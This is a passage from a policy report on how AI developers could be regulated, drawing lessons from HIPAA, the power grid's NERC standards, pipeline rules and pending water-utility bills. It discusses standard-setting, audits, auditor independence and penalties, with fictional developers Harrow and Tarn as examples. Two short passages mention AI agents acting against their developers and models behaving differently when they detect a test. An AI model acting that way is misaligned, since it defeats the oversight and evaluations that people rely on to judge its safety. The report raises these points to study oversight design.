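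5. NERC's board of trustees, which is independent of the utilities, decides whether to adopt the standard.
6. FERC approves the standard or sends it back. FERC can order NERC to address a particular subject by a deadline, but it can't write the standard itself.

NERC sorts voters into ten segments, such as transmission owners, power generators and small electricity users. The weighting stops the largest segment from outvoting the others. In a segment with at least ten voters, the score is:

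s = yes votes / (yes votes + no votes with comments)

A "no" vote without a written comment doesn't count. If every segment has at least ten voters, the result is the average of the segments' scores. Suppose only three segments vote. The transmission owners vote 80 to 20 in favour, the generators 60 to 40, and the small users split 5 to 5. The scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and their average is 0.63, so the draft fails even though 145 of the 210 voters (69 percent) supported it.

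A segment with fewer than ten voters loses part of its weight, so the protection for consumers fails when too few of them vote. Four of the ten segments have never had enough voters to carry full weight, and the two for electricity users are chronically short. Companies that own power plants, transmission lines and local networks can vote in several segments, and some respondents to the task force's survey complained that large utilities dominate as a result. NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* says that no two interest groups will dominate, but a voting formula can't ensure that consumers take part. Membership of the whole voting body fell by 15 percent between 2017 and 2024.

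NERC's board has a special power to complete a standard when the ordinary procedure fails to produce enough agreement. NERC had held this power for more than a decade before the board first used it in 2024. The board used it twice that year, both times for deadlocked standards that FERC had ordered. One was on keeping generators running in cold weather, and the other was on how solar and wind plants respond to disturbances.

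### What the industry left out, and how long a repair took

In August 2019 GAO reported that the grid standards did not fully cover NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a leading set of voluntary federal guidelines. GAO also found that FERC had approved the size thresholds without evaluating the risk of a coordinated attack on many sites. An attack that shut down four 500-megawatt plants, each below the 1,500-megawatt threshold, would remove 2,000 megawatts from the grid. GAO recommended that FERC consider changes on both points.

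A voluntary guide can reasonably differ from a binding standard, since a guide can recommend things that no auditor could check. The finding about coordinated attacks is more worrying. Each utility can judge how important its own plants are, but somebody has to consider all the plants together, and a vote among their owners is a poor way to do that.

FERC can order NERC to fill a gap in its standards, but filling it takes time. One example is CIP-015, which requires utilities to watch for intruders inside their most important networks. Earlier standards concentrated on the edge of the network, so an intruder who got past it could go unnoticed.

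FERC ordered the new standard in January 2023. NERC submitted it in June 2024, and FERC approved it in June 2025, 29 months after the order. FERC's review took 12 of those months, so the industry's voting explains only part of the delay. Utilities have until October 2028, more than five and a half years after the order, to comply at their control centres, and until 2030 at other sites.

When FERC approved CIP-015, the first intrusion-monitoring standard, it also told NERC to extend the monitoring to some access-control systems that the drafters had left out. The agenda in NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) lists the revised version for adoption that June. Under this procedure, the revision was under way more than two years before any utility had to comply with the original standard.

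NERC can move faster when FERC insists. After a rifle attack on the Metcalf substation in California, FERC gave NERC 90 days to write a physical security standard. In July 2026, FERC ordered standards for data centres and other large computing sites (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). These sites can disconnect without warning and upset the balance of the grid. The draft, which covers sites of 50 megawatts or more, passed its final ballot by mid-October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

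The work took longer than the four months between order and submission, because NERC had been studying sudden disconnections since 2022. An AI regulator could likewise start its research before it has the power, or the political support, to issue a rule.

NERC is now changing the procedure. In *Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Task Force*, Mark Henry of Texas RE, one of NERC's regional bodies, acknowledged past difficulty in keeping up with cybersecurity and technology. *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in February 2026 NERC's board accepted a plan to set priorities twice a year and create a faster route for urgent projects. Curry writes in *How Will the Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Affect Standards Development?* that a voting body of about 24 members would replace the large pools. Some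 utilities fear that a faster process will produce lower-quality standards, which NERC will then have to revise more often.

### Two plans for water utilities

Congress might next copy the grid model for water utilities. Hackers have been attacking these utilities in a coordinated campaign since late July 2026. Willson (2026) reported in *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* that they shut down the control system for the treatment plant and the well in Braham, Minnesota, a city of fewer than 2,000 people. Experts told Willson that the weaknesses were well known and easy to fix. Two bills before Congress would set security standards, and they differ mainly over who would write the standards.

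The House bill, *H.R. 2594* (2025), follows the grid statute closely. EPA would certify one independent body to write and enforce cybersecurity requirements, and its members would have owned or run water systems. EPA could approve a requirement, return it, or order the body to write one on a specific subject. Congress would authorise $10 million to start the body, and customers would ultimately pay for its work, as they do on the grid.

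However, the bill would give EPA less power to reject requirements than FERC has. FERC may approve a standard only if it is fair and in the public interest. EPA would have to approve any requirement it found "just, reasonable, and not unduly discriminatory or preferential", with no separate public-interest test. FERC gives "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise but may not defer to NERC about effects on competition. EPA would have to defer to the water body's expertise on the content of a requirement, and the bill has no exception for competition.

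EPA would have 90 days to return a requirement with specific recommendations. If the water body rejected them, EPA could either approve the requirement anyway or invite the body to negotiate. Nothing would force the body to accept the recommendations, so a utility could go without a needed rule for as long as the two sides disagreed. The bill also has no equivalent of NERC's six regional bodies, although it would cover wastewater plants and, according to Congressional Research Service figures, about 9,400 drinking water systems.

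The *Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026*, which Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced in August, would have EPA write the standards by notice and comment. EPA would have to work with NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and set up an advisory committee of utilities, trade associations and security experts. The industry could advise but would not vote on the standards. As under existing drinking water law, states with enough staff and expertise could take over enforcement. The bill sets deadlines for EPA's performance measures and its rules on state enforcement, but the passage that orders the drinking water standards sets no deadline for them.

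| Regime or bill | Who drafts | Who pays for the rule-making | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | HHS staff, after public comment | Taxpayers | HHS |
| Grid | Industry specialists, with support from NERC staff | Electricity customers, through charges on utilities; employers pay the specialists | FERC, but it cannot rewrite a standard |
| Pipelines | TSA staff | Taxpayers | TSA, with ratification by a federal oversight board |
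| H.R. 2594 | The water body's staff and members | Water customers, with initial federal money | EPA, with a duty to defer on technical content |
| Water Cyber Shield Act | EPA staff, with outside advisers | Taxpayers | EPA |

The American Water Works Association, a trade body, supports the industry-led plan (AWWA, 2025). The Congressional Research Service points out that water systems, unlike power networks, mostly aren't connected to one another. A failure at one usually stays in its own community, so water utilities have much less selfish reason than grid utilities to want strict rules for their neighbours.

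Neither bill had moved by late August 2026, according to Ampyx Cyber. H.R. 2594 had waited in committee since April 2025 without a hearing or a matching Senate bill. An earlier version died in the previous Congress with no action, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025). Schiff's office told Willson that the senator might try to add the Water Cyber Shield Act to a larger package before the end of the year. Republicans have long opposed such mandates, and Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the Senate committee that has the bill, argued in August that utilities needed more resources. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

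### An industry body for AI

The state AI laws leave much of the drafting to developers, each of which writes its own safety framework. Someone would have to write a common set of standards. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions in the state's law, but only the legislature can change them.

Christopher Covino, a cyber policy adviser, proposed an AI standards body like the power grid's in a 2024 article for CEPA, a think tank focused on US-European relations. Developers would write and enforce the standards, and a government agency would approve them and request new ones. Covino suggested building the body from the Frontier Model Forum, an association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on AI safety.

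Covino's argument was partly political. California's SB 1047 first proposed a new state division to regulate AI developers, but legislators cut it back after industry opposition. Covino thought Republicans in Congress would block a similar federal agency but might accept self-regulation, since Republicans had sponsored the water bill and the water industry had supported it. Covino also thought developers would prefer no regulation but might come to see an industry body as "the lesser of two evils". The water bill's lack of progress since then makes this argument less convincing.

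Covino acknowledged the danger of lax standards and regulatory capture, and proposed as remedies strong oversight, a role for civil society, and an agency with enough technical knowledge to supervise the body. The last condition is demanding, and a government that met it would also have many of the people it needed to write the rules itself.

NERC's members had long used voluntary standards and agreed on much of the engineering by the time Congress made the standards mandatory. The Frontier Model Forum is three years old, and its members are still working out how to test their products.

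### RAND's three regimes

Mitch and colleagues sketched three other ways to secure AI developers. Under the first, Congress would create an AI Safety and Security Institute in the Commerce Department to set and enforce standards for high-risk developers. Under the second, the government would buy AI only from developers that met its security standards. To do this, it would extend FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use. Under the third, an industry consortium would certify developers that chose to join and followed its rules.

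They rated each regime on the security it would achieve, the likelihood that developers would comply, and the burden on industry. The table gives their ratings, with the burden ratings restated so that "high" means a heavy burden. The entries on staff and funding are partly inferred from similar programmes.

| Regime | Who would staff and fund it | Security | Compliance | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
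| Government-enforced standards | Federal employees, paid by taxpayers | High | High | High |
| Federal purchasing | Federal employees set the rules; developers probably pay outside assessors | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Committees from industry and other groups; developers pay through fees | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |

Mitch and colleagues also considered self-regulation with some government help, such as shared intelligence about attackers. They rated it low on security and compliance but judged that it would impose little burden.

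These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they largely reflect how much legal force each regime has. A developer can avoid the purchasing rules by not selling to the government, so the rules would never cover Tarn, the fictional laboratory with no product. Certification is weaker still, because a developer that dislikes a strict standard can leave the consortium.

The government regime deserves its high ratings only if Congress gives the new institute enough money and the institute can recruit good people. OCR has strong legal powers but too few investigators to use them fully.

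Covino's proposal falls between the first and third regimes, and the RAND ratings don't cover it. Developers would draft the standards, as under certification, but the standards would be legally binding on developers whether or not they joined. That would remove the main weakness of a voluntary consortium, but it would also give a few companies a say over rules that bind their competitors.

### When the drafters are rivals

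AI developers know things that a regulator needs to know. Before TSA issued its 2021 measures, for example, pipeline operators could have told it which ones would not suit their control systems. An outsider who had never run a large training cluster could easily make the same kind of mistake when writing rules for model weights. NERC argues that involving industry early also prevents later disputes, and says that few of its standards face a challenge once it has submitted them for approval.

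But joint rule-making is safer among utilities than among AI developers. Most utilities have their own territory and do not compete for customers, and state regulators let many of them recover security costs through their prices. A frontier developer that spends more on security than its rivals may have to raise its prices or delay a model. Developers do have some reason to police each other, because a serious accident at one could bring new rules for all of them. But the accident could also send the careless company's customers to its competitors.

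With so few developers, a vote is easy to block. If five developers had one vote each and a standard needed two-thirds to pass, four would have to agree, so any two could block it. The two with the weakest security would gain the most from blocking it.

A designer could add other voters, as NERC does. Suppose there are six segments of equal weight: developers, cloud companies, business customers, independent researchers, civil society groups and public bodies. If every developer and cloud company voted against a standard and everyone else voted for it, it would get exactly two-thirds and pass. A single "no" vote from any other segment would defeat it. Google is both a developer and a cloud company, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in developers, so these two segments would often have the same interests. The other segments would also need enough money and staff to take part,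 or they would end up half-empty, like the grid's consumer segments.

Developers might also write rules that are too strict for newcomers. Suppose Harrow, the large fictional developer, proposes that every company keep its model weights in a data centre that it owns. Harrow already does this, but Tarn rents its computing and would have to spend billions or stop work. The rule sounds like good security, and Harrow's engineers may sincerely believe in it, but a rented data centre with strict access controls might protect the weights just as well. An official who doesn't understand the technology would struggle to tell whether the rule was meant to prevent theft or shut out Tarn.

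For this reason, a law that borrows the grid model should keep the clause that H.R. 2594 drops, which forbids the regulator to defer to industry about competition. It should also require the industry body to state which attack or failure each rule would prevent, and whether a cheaper measure would do the same. The law would also need to specify what rivals may discuss, because AI developers that agreed to hold back a product could face an antitrust suit. NERC's board meetings open with a reminder of its antitrust guidelines.

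The European Union instead had thirteen independent experts lead the drafting of its Code of Practice. They took comments from developers and about a thousand other participants, and finished in roughly ten months. The Commission then assessed whether the code was adequate. This process let developers comment on the rules without being able to veto them. It also depended on experts willing to do a great deal of work in a short time, which may be hard to repeat every year.

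For AI in the United States, it would be better for an agency to write the binding rules, with advice from developers, security specialists and independent researchers. The agency could set lasting duties, such as testing models before release, through notice and comment. It could put technical details, such as a daily data limit, in a separate document that expired after 18 months unless the agency renewed or changed it. Outside specialists could propose revisions, with a published vote and written reasons, but the agency should be free to write its own text if they missed a deadline or proposed something weak. Congress would have to clearly authorise this quicker procedure, or a court could strike down the technical details, as nearly happened to EPA's memorandum.

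The agency would need engineers who could earn far more at a developer. A compulsory fee on developers could help pay for them. If six developers equally shared a budget of $60 million a year, each would pay $10 million. That is 2 percent of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold and a much smaller percentage for the largest. Congress should set the formula in law so that developers can't threaten to withhold the money during a dispute. Specialists on loan from developers could help with particular questions, but they should not draft rules that would affect their employer's rivals. The agency should also publish who pays their salaries.

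## Auditing developers and penalising failures

An agency can write a good rule and still not know whether anyone follows it. Hospitals, utilities and pipeline operators all check themselves to some extent. The three regimes differ in how often an outsider also checks them and in how the regulator responds to a bad result.

### Two rounds of HIPAA audits

In 2009 the HITECH Act required HHS to audit health organisations periodically but did not specify how many or how often. By the end of 2024, OCR had completed two rounds.

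For its first HIPAA audits, in 2011 and 2012, OCR hired the accounting firm KPMG to visit 115 organisations for three to five working days each. *HIPAA Privacy, Security and Breach Notification Audits* (Rinker, 2013), a conference presentation by an OCR official, describes the results. Only 13 organisations had no findings against them. Of the 59 health care providers checked on security, 58 had at least one security problem. Two-thirds of all the organisations checked on security had no complete and accurate risk assessment, although most of the Security Rule's other duties depend on one.

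The auditors recorded a cause for each of their 980 findings and observations. The most common cause, at 30 percent, was that the organisation did not know about the requirement. This is unlikely to be a big problem at an AI developer with a large legal department. Two other difficulties that Rinker listed are more relevant. Some organisations produced brand-new policies but had not trained anyone on them, and some deliberately misled the auditors.

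The second round of audits, in 2016 and 2017, covered 207 organisations, 41 of them business associates. It was cheaper and less thorough than the first. Organisations had ten working days to upload documents, which the HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) reviewed without a visit. According to OCR's *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020), it checked 63 hospitals, insurers and other directly covered organisations on security. Nine had an adequate risk analysis, and four were adequately managing the risks they had identified. Sixteen gave no evidence of a serious attempt to comply with the risk management requirement.

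The department's own watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, criticised the programme in *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (November 2024). It found that the second round had checked at most eight of the 180 items in OCR's audit protocol. Only two of the eight came from the Security Rule, and both concerned management. The auditors checked no physical or technical safeguards, so they would not have examined the type of login control that Change Healthcare lacked.

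OCR found serious problems at more than 70 organisations but opened follow-up reviews of only three, and it did not require the others to fix anything. OCR replied that the audits were voluntary and meant to help, and that requiring fixes might discourage organisations from taking part. It added that the law lets an organisation pay a penalty instead of agreeing to a corrective plan. The Inspector General answered that an organisation that pays must still obey the rule.

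Both were partly right, because the duty to comply survives a penalty but OCR cannot ask a court to order repairs. OCR has asked Congress for that power. In July 2026 the HHS Office of Inspector General closed three of its four recommendations as implemented and the fourth, on ensuring that organisations correct their failings promptly, as unimplemented.

A lack of money explains much of this. OCR had 130 investigators in fiscal year 2010 and 91 in 2023, while annual complaints, including those about civil rights, rose from 11,426 to 46,401. Complaints per investigator rose from 88 to 510. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA* for 2024 says that OCR started no audits that year because it lacked the funds. A web page that HHS last reviewed on 31 December 2024 seems to contradict this, saying that a new round of 50 audits had begun, on the provisions most relevant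 to hacking and ransomware.

### The odds of an audit

A company's yearly chance of an audit, if the regulator chooses at random, is:

p = A / N

Here A is the number of audits a year and N is the number of organisations covered. OCR carried out 322 audits from 2011 to 2024, an average of 23 a year. It recently estimated that there are 822,600 directly covered organisations and 1,000,000 business associates, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *OCR Enforcement Activity*. An organisation's yearly chance of being audited is therefore 23 / 1,822,600, or about one in 79,000. Even in 2016 and 2017, when OCR averaged 103.5 audits a year, the chance was only about one in 17,600.

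An organisation that reports a large breach will face an investigation anyway, so these odds understate its total exposure. But a hospital that has had no breach can reasonably assume that the government will never look at its risk assessment.

Suppose a regulator oversees ten AI developers. At OCR's average of 23 audits a year, it could audit each developer twice a year. With OCR's 91 investigators, it could assign nine people to each. Auditing a frontier developer would take far longer than the week a KPMG team spent at a clinic, but the regulator could still audit every developer thoroughly each year. It would not need to sample developers, and it would have little excuse for checking only eight items out of 180.

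### How the grid finds its violations

At least once every three years, NERC's six regional bodies audit the companies that run the power grid's transmission network or balance its supply and demand. They audit other companies on a schedule based on risk. Between audits, they can make shorter spot checks on a few requirements. They ask for self-certifications, in which a utility states in writing whether it has complied with selected requirements. FERC's staff also audit a few utilities each year and publish the lessons without naming the companies.

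Utilities find and report most violations themselves. The share varies from year to year but has generally been well over half. This may mean that utilities watch themselves closely, but it could also mean that auditors miss a lot of what utilities don't report.

Utilities report their own violations partly because NERC treats self-reported violations more leniently, but this encourages reporting only if an audit might otherwise find the problem. Suppose a violation would cost a utility $1 million if an auditor found it and $100,000 if the utility reported it first. If the auditor has a 60 percent chance of finding it, staying silent costs $600,000 on average, so reporting is cheaper. If the chance is 5 percent, staying silent costs $50,000 on average, and a utility that cared only about money would not report. A health organisation facing odds of one in 79,000 would have almost no financial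 reason to report a violation.

The odds for AI developers could be closer to those in the first case. If a law limited access to a model's full weights to 30 people and the developer discovered that 40 had access, the developer would have good reason to report the mistake before the annual audit.

### Pipeline operators test themselves to a plan

In addition to its security plan, a critical pipeline operator must send TSA a plan each year for testing its defences, and TSA must approve it. Under the 2023 version of TSA's directive, the operator must assess all its security measures at least once every three years and report the results annually. TSA's inspectors can then compare what the operator did with what it promised.

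Under this arrangement, a small agency does not have to test every valve controller itself. The weakness is that the operator arranges the tests, so inspectors must know enough to notice when a test was too easy. TSA has not always had such inspectors. GAO found in 2018 that TSA's pipeline security branch had only one employee in 2014.

The approved testing plan would be worth copying in AI regulation. A developer knows which of its systems hold model weights and which safeguards changed last month, so it can draft a better plan than an outsider could. The regulator should be able to add its own tests without telling the developer about them in advance.

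### The Illinois audit

The audit duty that sets Illinois apart from California and New York starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Every year the developer must hire "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" (statute quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). The law has detailed rules on the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the report (Davis Wright Tremaine). LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315*, also lists rules on the auditor's access and on keeping records.

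Legislators amended the audit provisions before passing them. The local news outlet Rewind 93.5 reported that the amendments clarified who could be an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect trade secrets. Legislators were responding to concerns from Senate Republicans, the state emergency management agency, a group called Secure AI, and Anthropic, one of the companies that will have to pay for an audit. Anthropic's involvement doesn't make the provisions bad, and the company probably knows better than most legislators what an auditor would need to see.

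The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the audit as a significant change from self-reported compliance, and compares it with audit duties for online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. The audit improves on California's law, which relies on the attorney general to discover that a company has broken its promises. But the auditor checks compliance with the Illinois Act's framework requirements, as Morrison Foerster explains, and the developer writes the framework. If the developer made only vague promises, the auditor would have as little to check as California's investigators do.

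The consequences of a bad report are also unclear. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and Wilson Sonsini points out that it expressly rules out private lawsuits. If the attorney general's staff are too busy to read the reports, or don't understand them, Illinois could, like OCR, find serious problems and fail to act on most of them.

### Assessors inside the companies

Some developers have done more than any American law requires. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside assessments of subjects such as hacking, deception and how long the model could work on its own. These outside testers generally see much less of the company than of the model.

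The evaluation organisation METR has gradually gained wider access. Early in 2026 it ran a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents used inside those companies would act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. The companies decided which confidential details METR could publish, so METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions had been left out, except where the report noted otherwise.

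METR also reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on models that automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists some of the evidence METR used, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one that covered changes it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix on how the two differed. Readers can therefore see where METR's opinion changed after it talked to Anthropic, which few audit reports allow.

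Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay a report.

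METR's access to Anthropic is less secure than a bank examiner's access to a bank. The examiner works for the government and has a legal right to be there, so the bank cannot end the arrangement if it dislikes the findings. METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company agreed to have them. Anthropic has little reason to withdraw that agreement while the findings are mild, but it might reconsider if a report threatened to delay a major release.

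The right to ask for a delay could also mean that an assessor finds a problem before a model's release but publishes it two months later, when millions of people may already be using the model. A law could allow redactions and short delays in the public version but require the assessor to send the full version to the regulator immediately. The public version should include a statement like METR's on whether the missing material affects the conclusions.

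The table shows how much the arrangements differ.

| Arrangement | Who checks, and how often | Against what | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | OCR or its contractors; two completed rounds from 2011 to 2024 | Selected parts of the HIPAA rules | Overall results, without organisations' names |
| Grid | NERC's regional bodies; at least every three years for the main network operators | NERC's standards | Very little about individual security violations |
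| Pipelines | The operator each year, then TSA's inspectors | The directive and the operator's approved plans | Very little |
| Illinois, from 2028 | An outside auditor that the developer hires; every year | The Act's framework requirements | Audit results, under the Act's publication rules |
| Anthropic and METR | Six METR staff with access like an employee's | No statutory standard | METR's reports, with narrow redactions |
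| OpenAI's assessors | Four organisations, each within an agreed scope | No statutory standard | The assessors' reports, possibly redacted or delayed |

### What an auditor can verify

An auditor can already check many of the things a developer promises to do. Suppose the framework of Harrow, the large fictional developer, says that two people must approve every copy of its model weights. The auditor can take the log of copies made during the year, choose 100 at random and ask for both approvals. If 2 percent of all copies lacked an approval, the chance that the sample would miss every one of them is:

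0.98^100 ≈ 0.13

The auditor would therefore find at least one failure 87 percent of the time. If the records are computerised, it may be practical to check every copy, which removes the sampling error.

Even a perfect log wouldn't prove that the control works, because a copy made by another route might not appear in it. A good auditor would also use an ordinary engineer's account to try to copy the weights without approval. KPMG's experience with newly written policies shows why the auditor needs dated records from throughout the year and interviews with the people who are supposed to follow the policy.

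The same methods work for much of a safety framework. An auditor can find out whether Harrow ran the tests it promised, how many attempts the testers made, whether they used a version of the model that could refuse, and who approved the release. If the framework requires extra safeguards at a certain test score, the auditor can check the score and when the safeguards came into use.

No auditor can certify today that the model itself is safe. Testers cannot rule out dangerous behaviour, and a model that detects a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Competent auditors could also agree on every test result but disagree about how much risk is acceptable, because no law or professional standard specifies a figure.

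Better access reduces these problems but does not remove them. Under the EU Code of Practice, as Kodama and Chen summarise it, evaluators should have adequate access, which may include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and a version with few safeguards. Signatories should also engage qualified outside evaluators for a new model, unless it counts as similarly safe to an earlier one or safer. That exception makes sense for minor updates, but someone has to judge whether a new model qualifies, and the developer benefits if it does.

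An audit report should therefore separate findings from expert opinions. "Harrow followed its framework in 2028, with three exceptions" is a finding that another auditor could confirm. "We found no evidence that the model can help an amateur make a nerve agent" is an expert opinion, and the report should give the methods used, the time spent and the strongest reason to doubt it. A single certificate covering both would lead customers and officials to treat the opinion as equally reliable.

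### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Illinois requires an independent auditor but lets the developer hire one. An auditor that wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. The law's conflict-of-interest rules can exclude a firm that owns shares in the developer or sells it other services, but they can't remove the incentive created by the audit fee itself.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) provides unusually good evidence on how much this matters. It describes an experiment that Esther Duflo and three other economists ran with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had engineers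 repeat some of the measurements.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit on particles in their smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. The repeat measurements may have been just as important, and it is easier to remeasure smoke than a model's behaviour. AI developers are also far more prominent than a factory in Gujarat, so an auditor that missed something serious at one could lose its reputation. Still, the gap between 7 and 59 percent is so large that a legislator should need a strong reason to let developers choose their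 own auditors.

The grid offers a workable alternative. Utilities fund NERC and its regional bodies through compulsory charges, but a utility can't choose its auditor or withhold the money after a bad audit. An AI regulator could collect audit fees in the same way, assign an auditor to each developer and change the assignment every few years. Rotation would also help keep embedded assessors independent, since they may grow friendly with the staff they work beside. Bank regulators rotate their lead examiners partly for this reason.

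The shortage of qualified auditors is harder to fix. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few organisations could replace it. If the law disqualified everyone who had recently worked for a developer or accepted its help, there might be nobody left who understood the systems. For the first few years, it would be more realistic to accept auditors with some past connections to developers, publish those connections and have a second team repeat part of each audit. Checks on the security of model weights can start without delay, because established security firms know how to do most of that work.

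### Penalties and repairs

HIPAA's penalties depend on how blameworthy the organisation was. The table gives the amounts before inflation adjustments, which have since raised them by more than 40 percent. The yearly limits are the ones OCR has applied since 2019.

| What the organisation knew or did | Minimum per violation | Yearly limit for violations of the same requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know, and could not reasonably have known | $100 | $25,000 |
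| Had reasonable cause, without wilful neglect | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Wilful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $10,000 | $250,000 |
| Wilful neglect, not corrected within 30 days | $50,000 | $1.5 million |

The sixfold difference between the last two limits gives even a careless organisation a strong reason to fix the problem quickly. An AI law could use the same idea. But the limits are low for a national insurer, and MD Anderson's successful appeal shows that courts can overturn penalties.

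OCR usually negotiates a settlement instead of imposing a penalty. The organisation pays less than the potential maximum and, in most cases, accepts a corrective action plan, which OCR monitors for about one to three years. Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system, settled for $950,000 in February 2024 after a security incident in 2017. It also agreed to do a proper risk analysis, write a plan to deal with the risks, revise its policies and train its staff. The plan probably did more for patients than the payment, but it came more than six years after the incident.

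Since January 2021, the law has also required OCR to take into account any "recognized security practices" that an organisation can show it had in place for at least the previous 12 months. OCR may then reduce a fine, end an audit early or ask for milder remedies. The practices include NIST's guidelines and the health care practices that HHS produces with industry. Organisations that lack them face no extra penalty.

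The 12-month condition is clever because it prevents a company from earning the credit by buying new security after a breach. A similar credit would suit the protection of model weights, but it would be premature for model behaviour. A legislature would have to name practices that specialists still disagree about, and a developer could claim the credit for following a method that turned out not to work.

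The grid's penalties can be much heavier. The maximum is now more than $1.5 million per violation per day. In January 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of the security standards. It rated 13 of them as serious risks and listed managers' lack of involvement among the causes. NERC withheld the company's name, but journalists soon identified it as Duke Energy, one of the largest American utilities.

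That single penalty was slightly more than the $9,944,612 that the HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) reported obtaining from all 22 of its settlements and penalties in 2024. But it was tiny compared with Duke's 2018 revenue of about $24.5 billion, which works out to $10 million roughly every three and a half hours.

Since 2020, FERC and NERC have kept almost all details of security violations confidential, because a description of a utility's weaknesses could help an attacker. The concern is reasonable, but secrecy also protects the utility's reputation. An AI regulator could publish a developer's name, the duty it broke and the penalty as soon as the case ended, and withhold the technical details until the developer had fixed the problem.

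TSA's fines are the smallest of the three. When TSA issued its first pipeline directives in 2021, the maximum fine was about $12,000 per violation, though each day could count as a separate violation. A pipeline company probably cares more about getting TSA to approve its plan, and about avoiding a shutdown like Colonial Pipeline's, than about a fine of that size.

### When a fine changes a decision

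Under New York's RAISE Act, a developer's first violation can cost it as much as $1 million, and each later one as much as $3 million. Illinois also treats later violations separately, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), and Rewind 93.5 reports a maximum penalty of $3 million per violation. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the laws' $500 million threshold.

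If a company cares only about money, a fine changes its decision when:

q × F > C

Here q is the chance that the regulator finds the violation and collects the fine, F is the fine, and C is what the company saves by breaking the rule. Suppose the rule requires a developer to finish its safety tests before release, and each day of delay costs the company 10 percent of its daily revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that is about $137,000 a day. If the company were certain to pay a $1 million fine for releasing early, it would wait up to a week to finish the tests. If the chance of paying were only 50 percent, it would wait less than four days.

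Harrow has $6 billion in revenue, so on the same assumption each day of delay would cost it about $1.64 million. The fine would be less than the cost of 15 hours of delay. The EU Code's recommended 20 working days of outside testing, or about 28 calendar days, would cost Harrow $46 million. To make waiting cheaper, the fine would have to exceed $46 million if detection were certain and $92 million if the chance of detection were 50 percent.

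Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach that level. The Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Harrow, 3 percent is $180 million. The €15 million figure matters for a company like Tarn, the fictional laboratory with no revenue, because a limit based only on revenue would be zero. An American law could instead use a percentage of revenue or of research spending, whichever is larger.

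The way a court counts violations could matter even more than the maximum penalty. If Harrow skipped 100 required tests, a court might count one violation or 100. At New York's rates, the maximum would be $1 million for one violation and could be $298 million for 100. The grid's maximum of more than $1.5 million a day avoids some of this uncertainty. It would also cancel nearly all of Harrow's gain from an early release if the regulator discovered the violation and charged the full amount, though Duke's penalty suggests that regulators rarely charge the maximum.

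A developer publicly found to have lied about its tests could also lose customers, staff and government contracts, and those losses might be much larger than any fine in the state laws. But concern for reputation restrains developers less when customers can't tell a serious failure from a technical one, or when every competitor has a similar record.

For most failures, the regulator should first try to get the problem fixed. Mitch and colleagues include corrective action plans in all three of their proposed regimes, and their government-run version adds graduated penalties, public disclosure and the power to suspend operations. A serious audit finding could automatically give the developer a deadline, say 30 days, to repair the problem or agree a dated plan with the regulator. A different auditor would then check the repair. If it wasn't finished on time, daily penalties would begin without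 a new investigation, at a rate high enough that the developer could not profit from waiting.

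## Taking in complaints and incident reports

An auditor who visits a company once a year sees little of what happens on the other days. To learn about those days, regulators depend on complaints from outsiders and on companies' reports of their own failures. OCR receives many complaints and many such reports, but grid and pipeline regulators rely almost entirely on what operators report.

### A HIPAA complaint from filing to outcome

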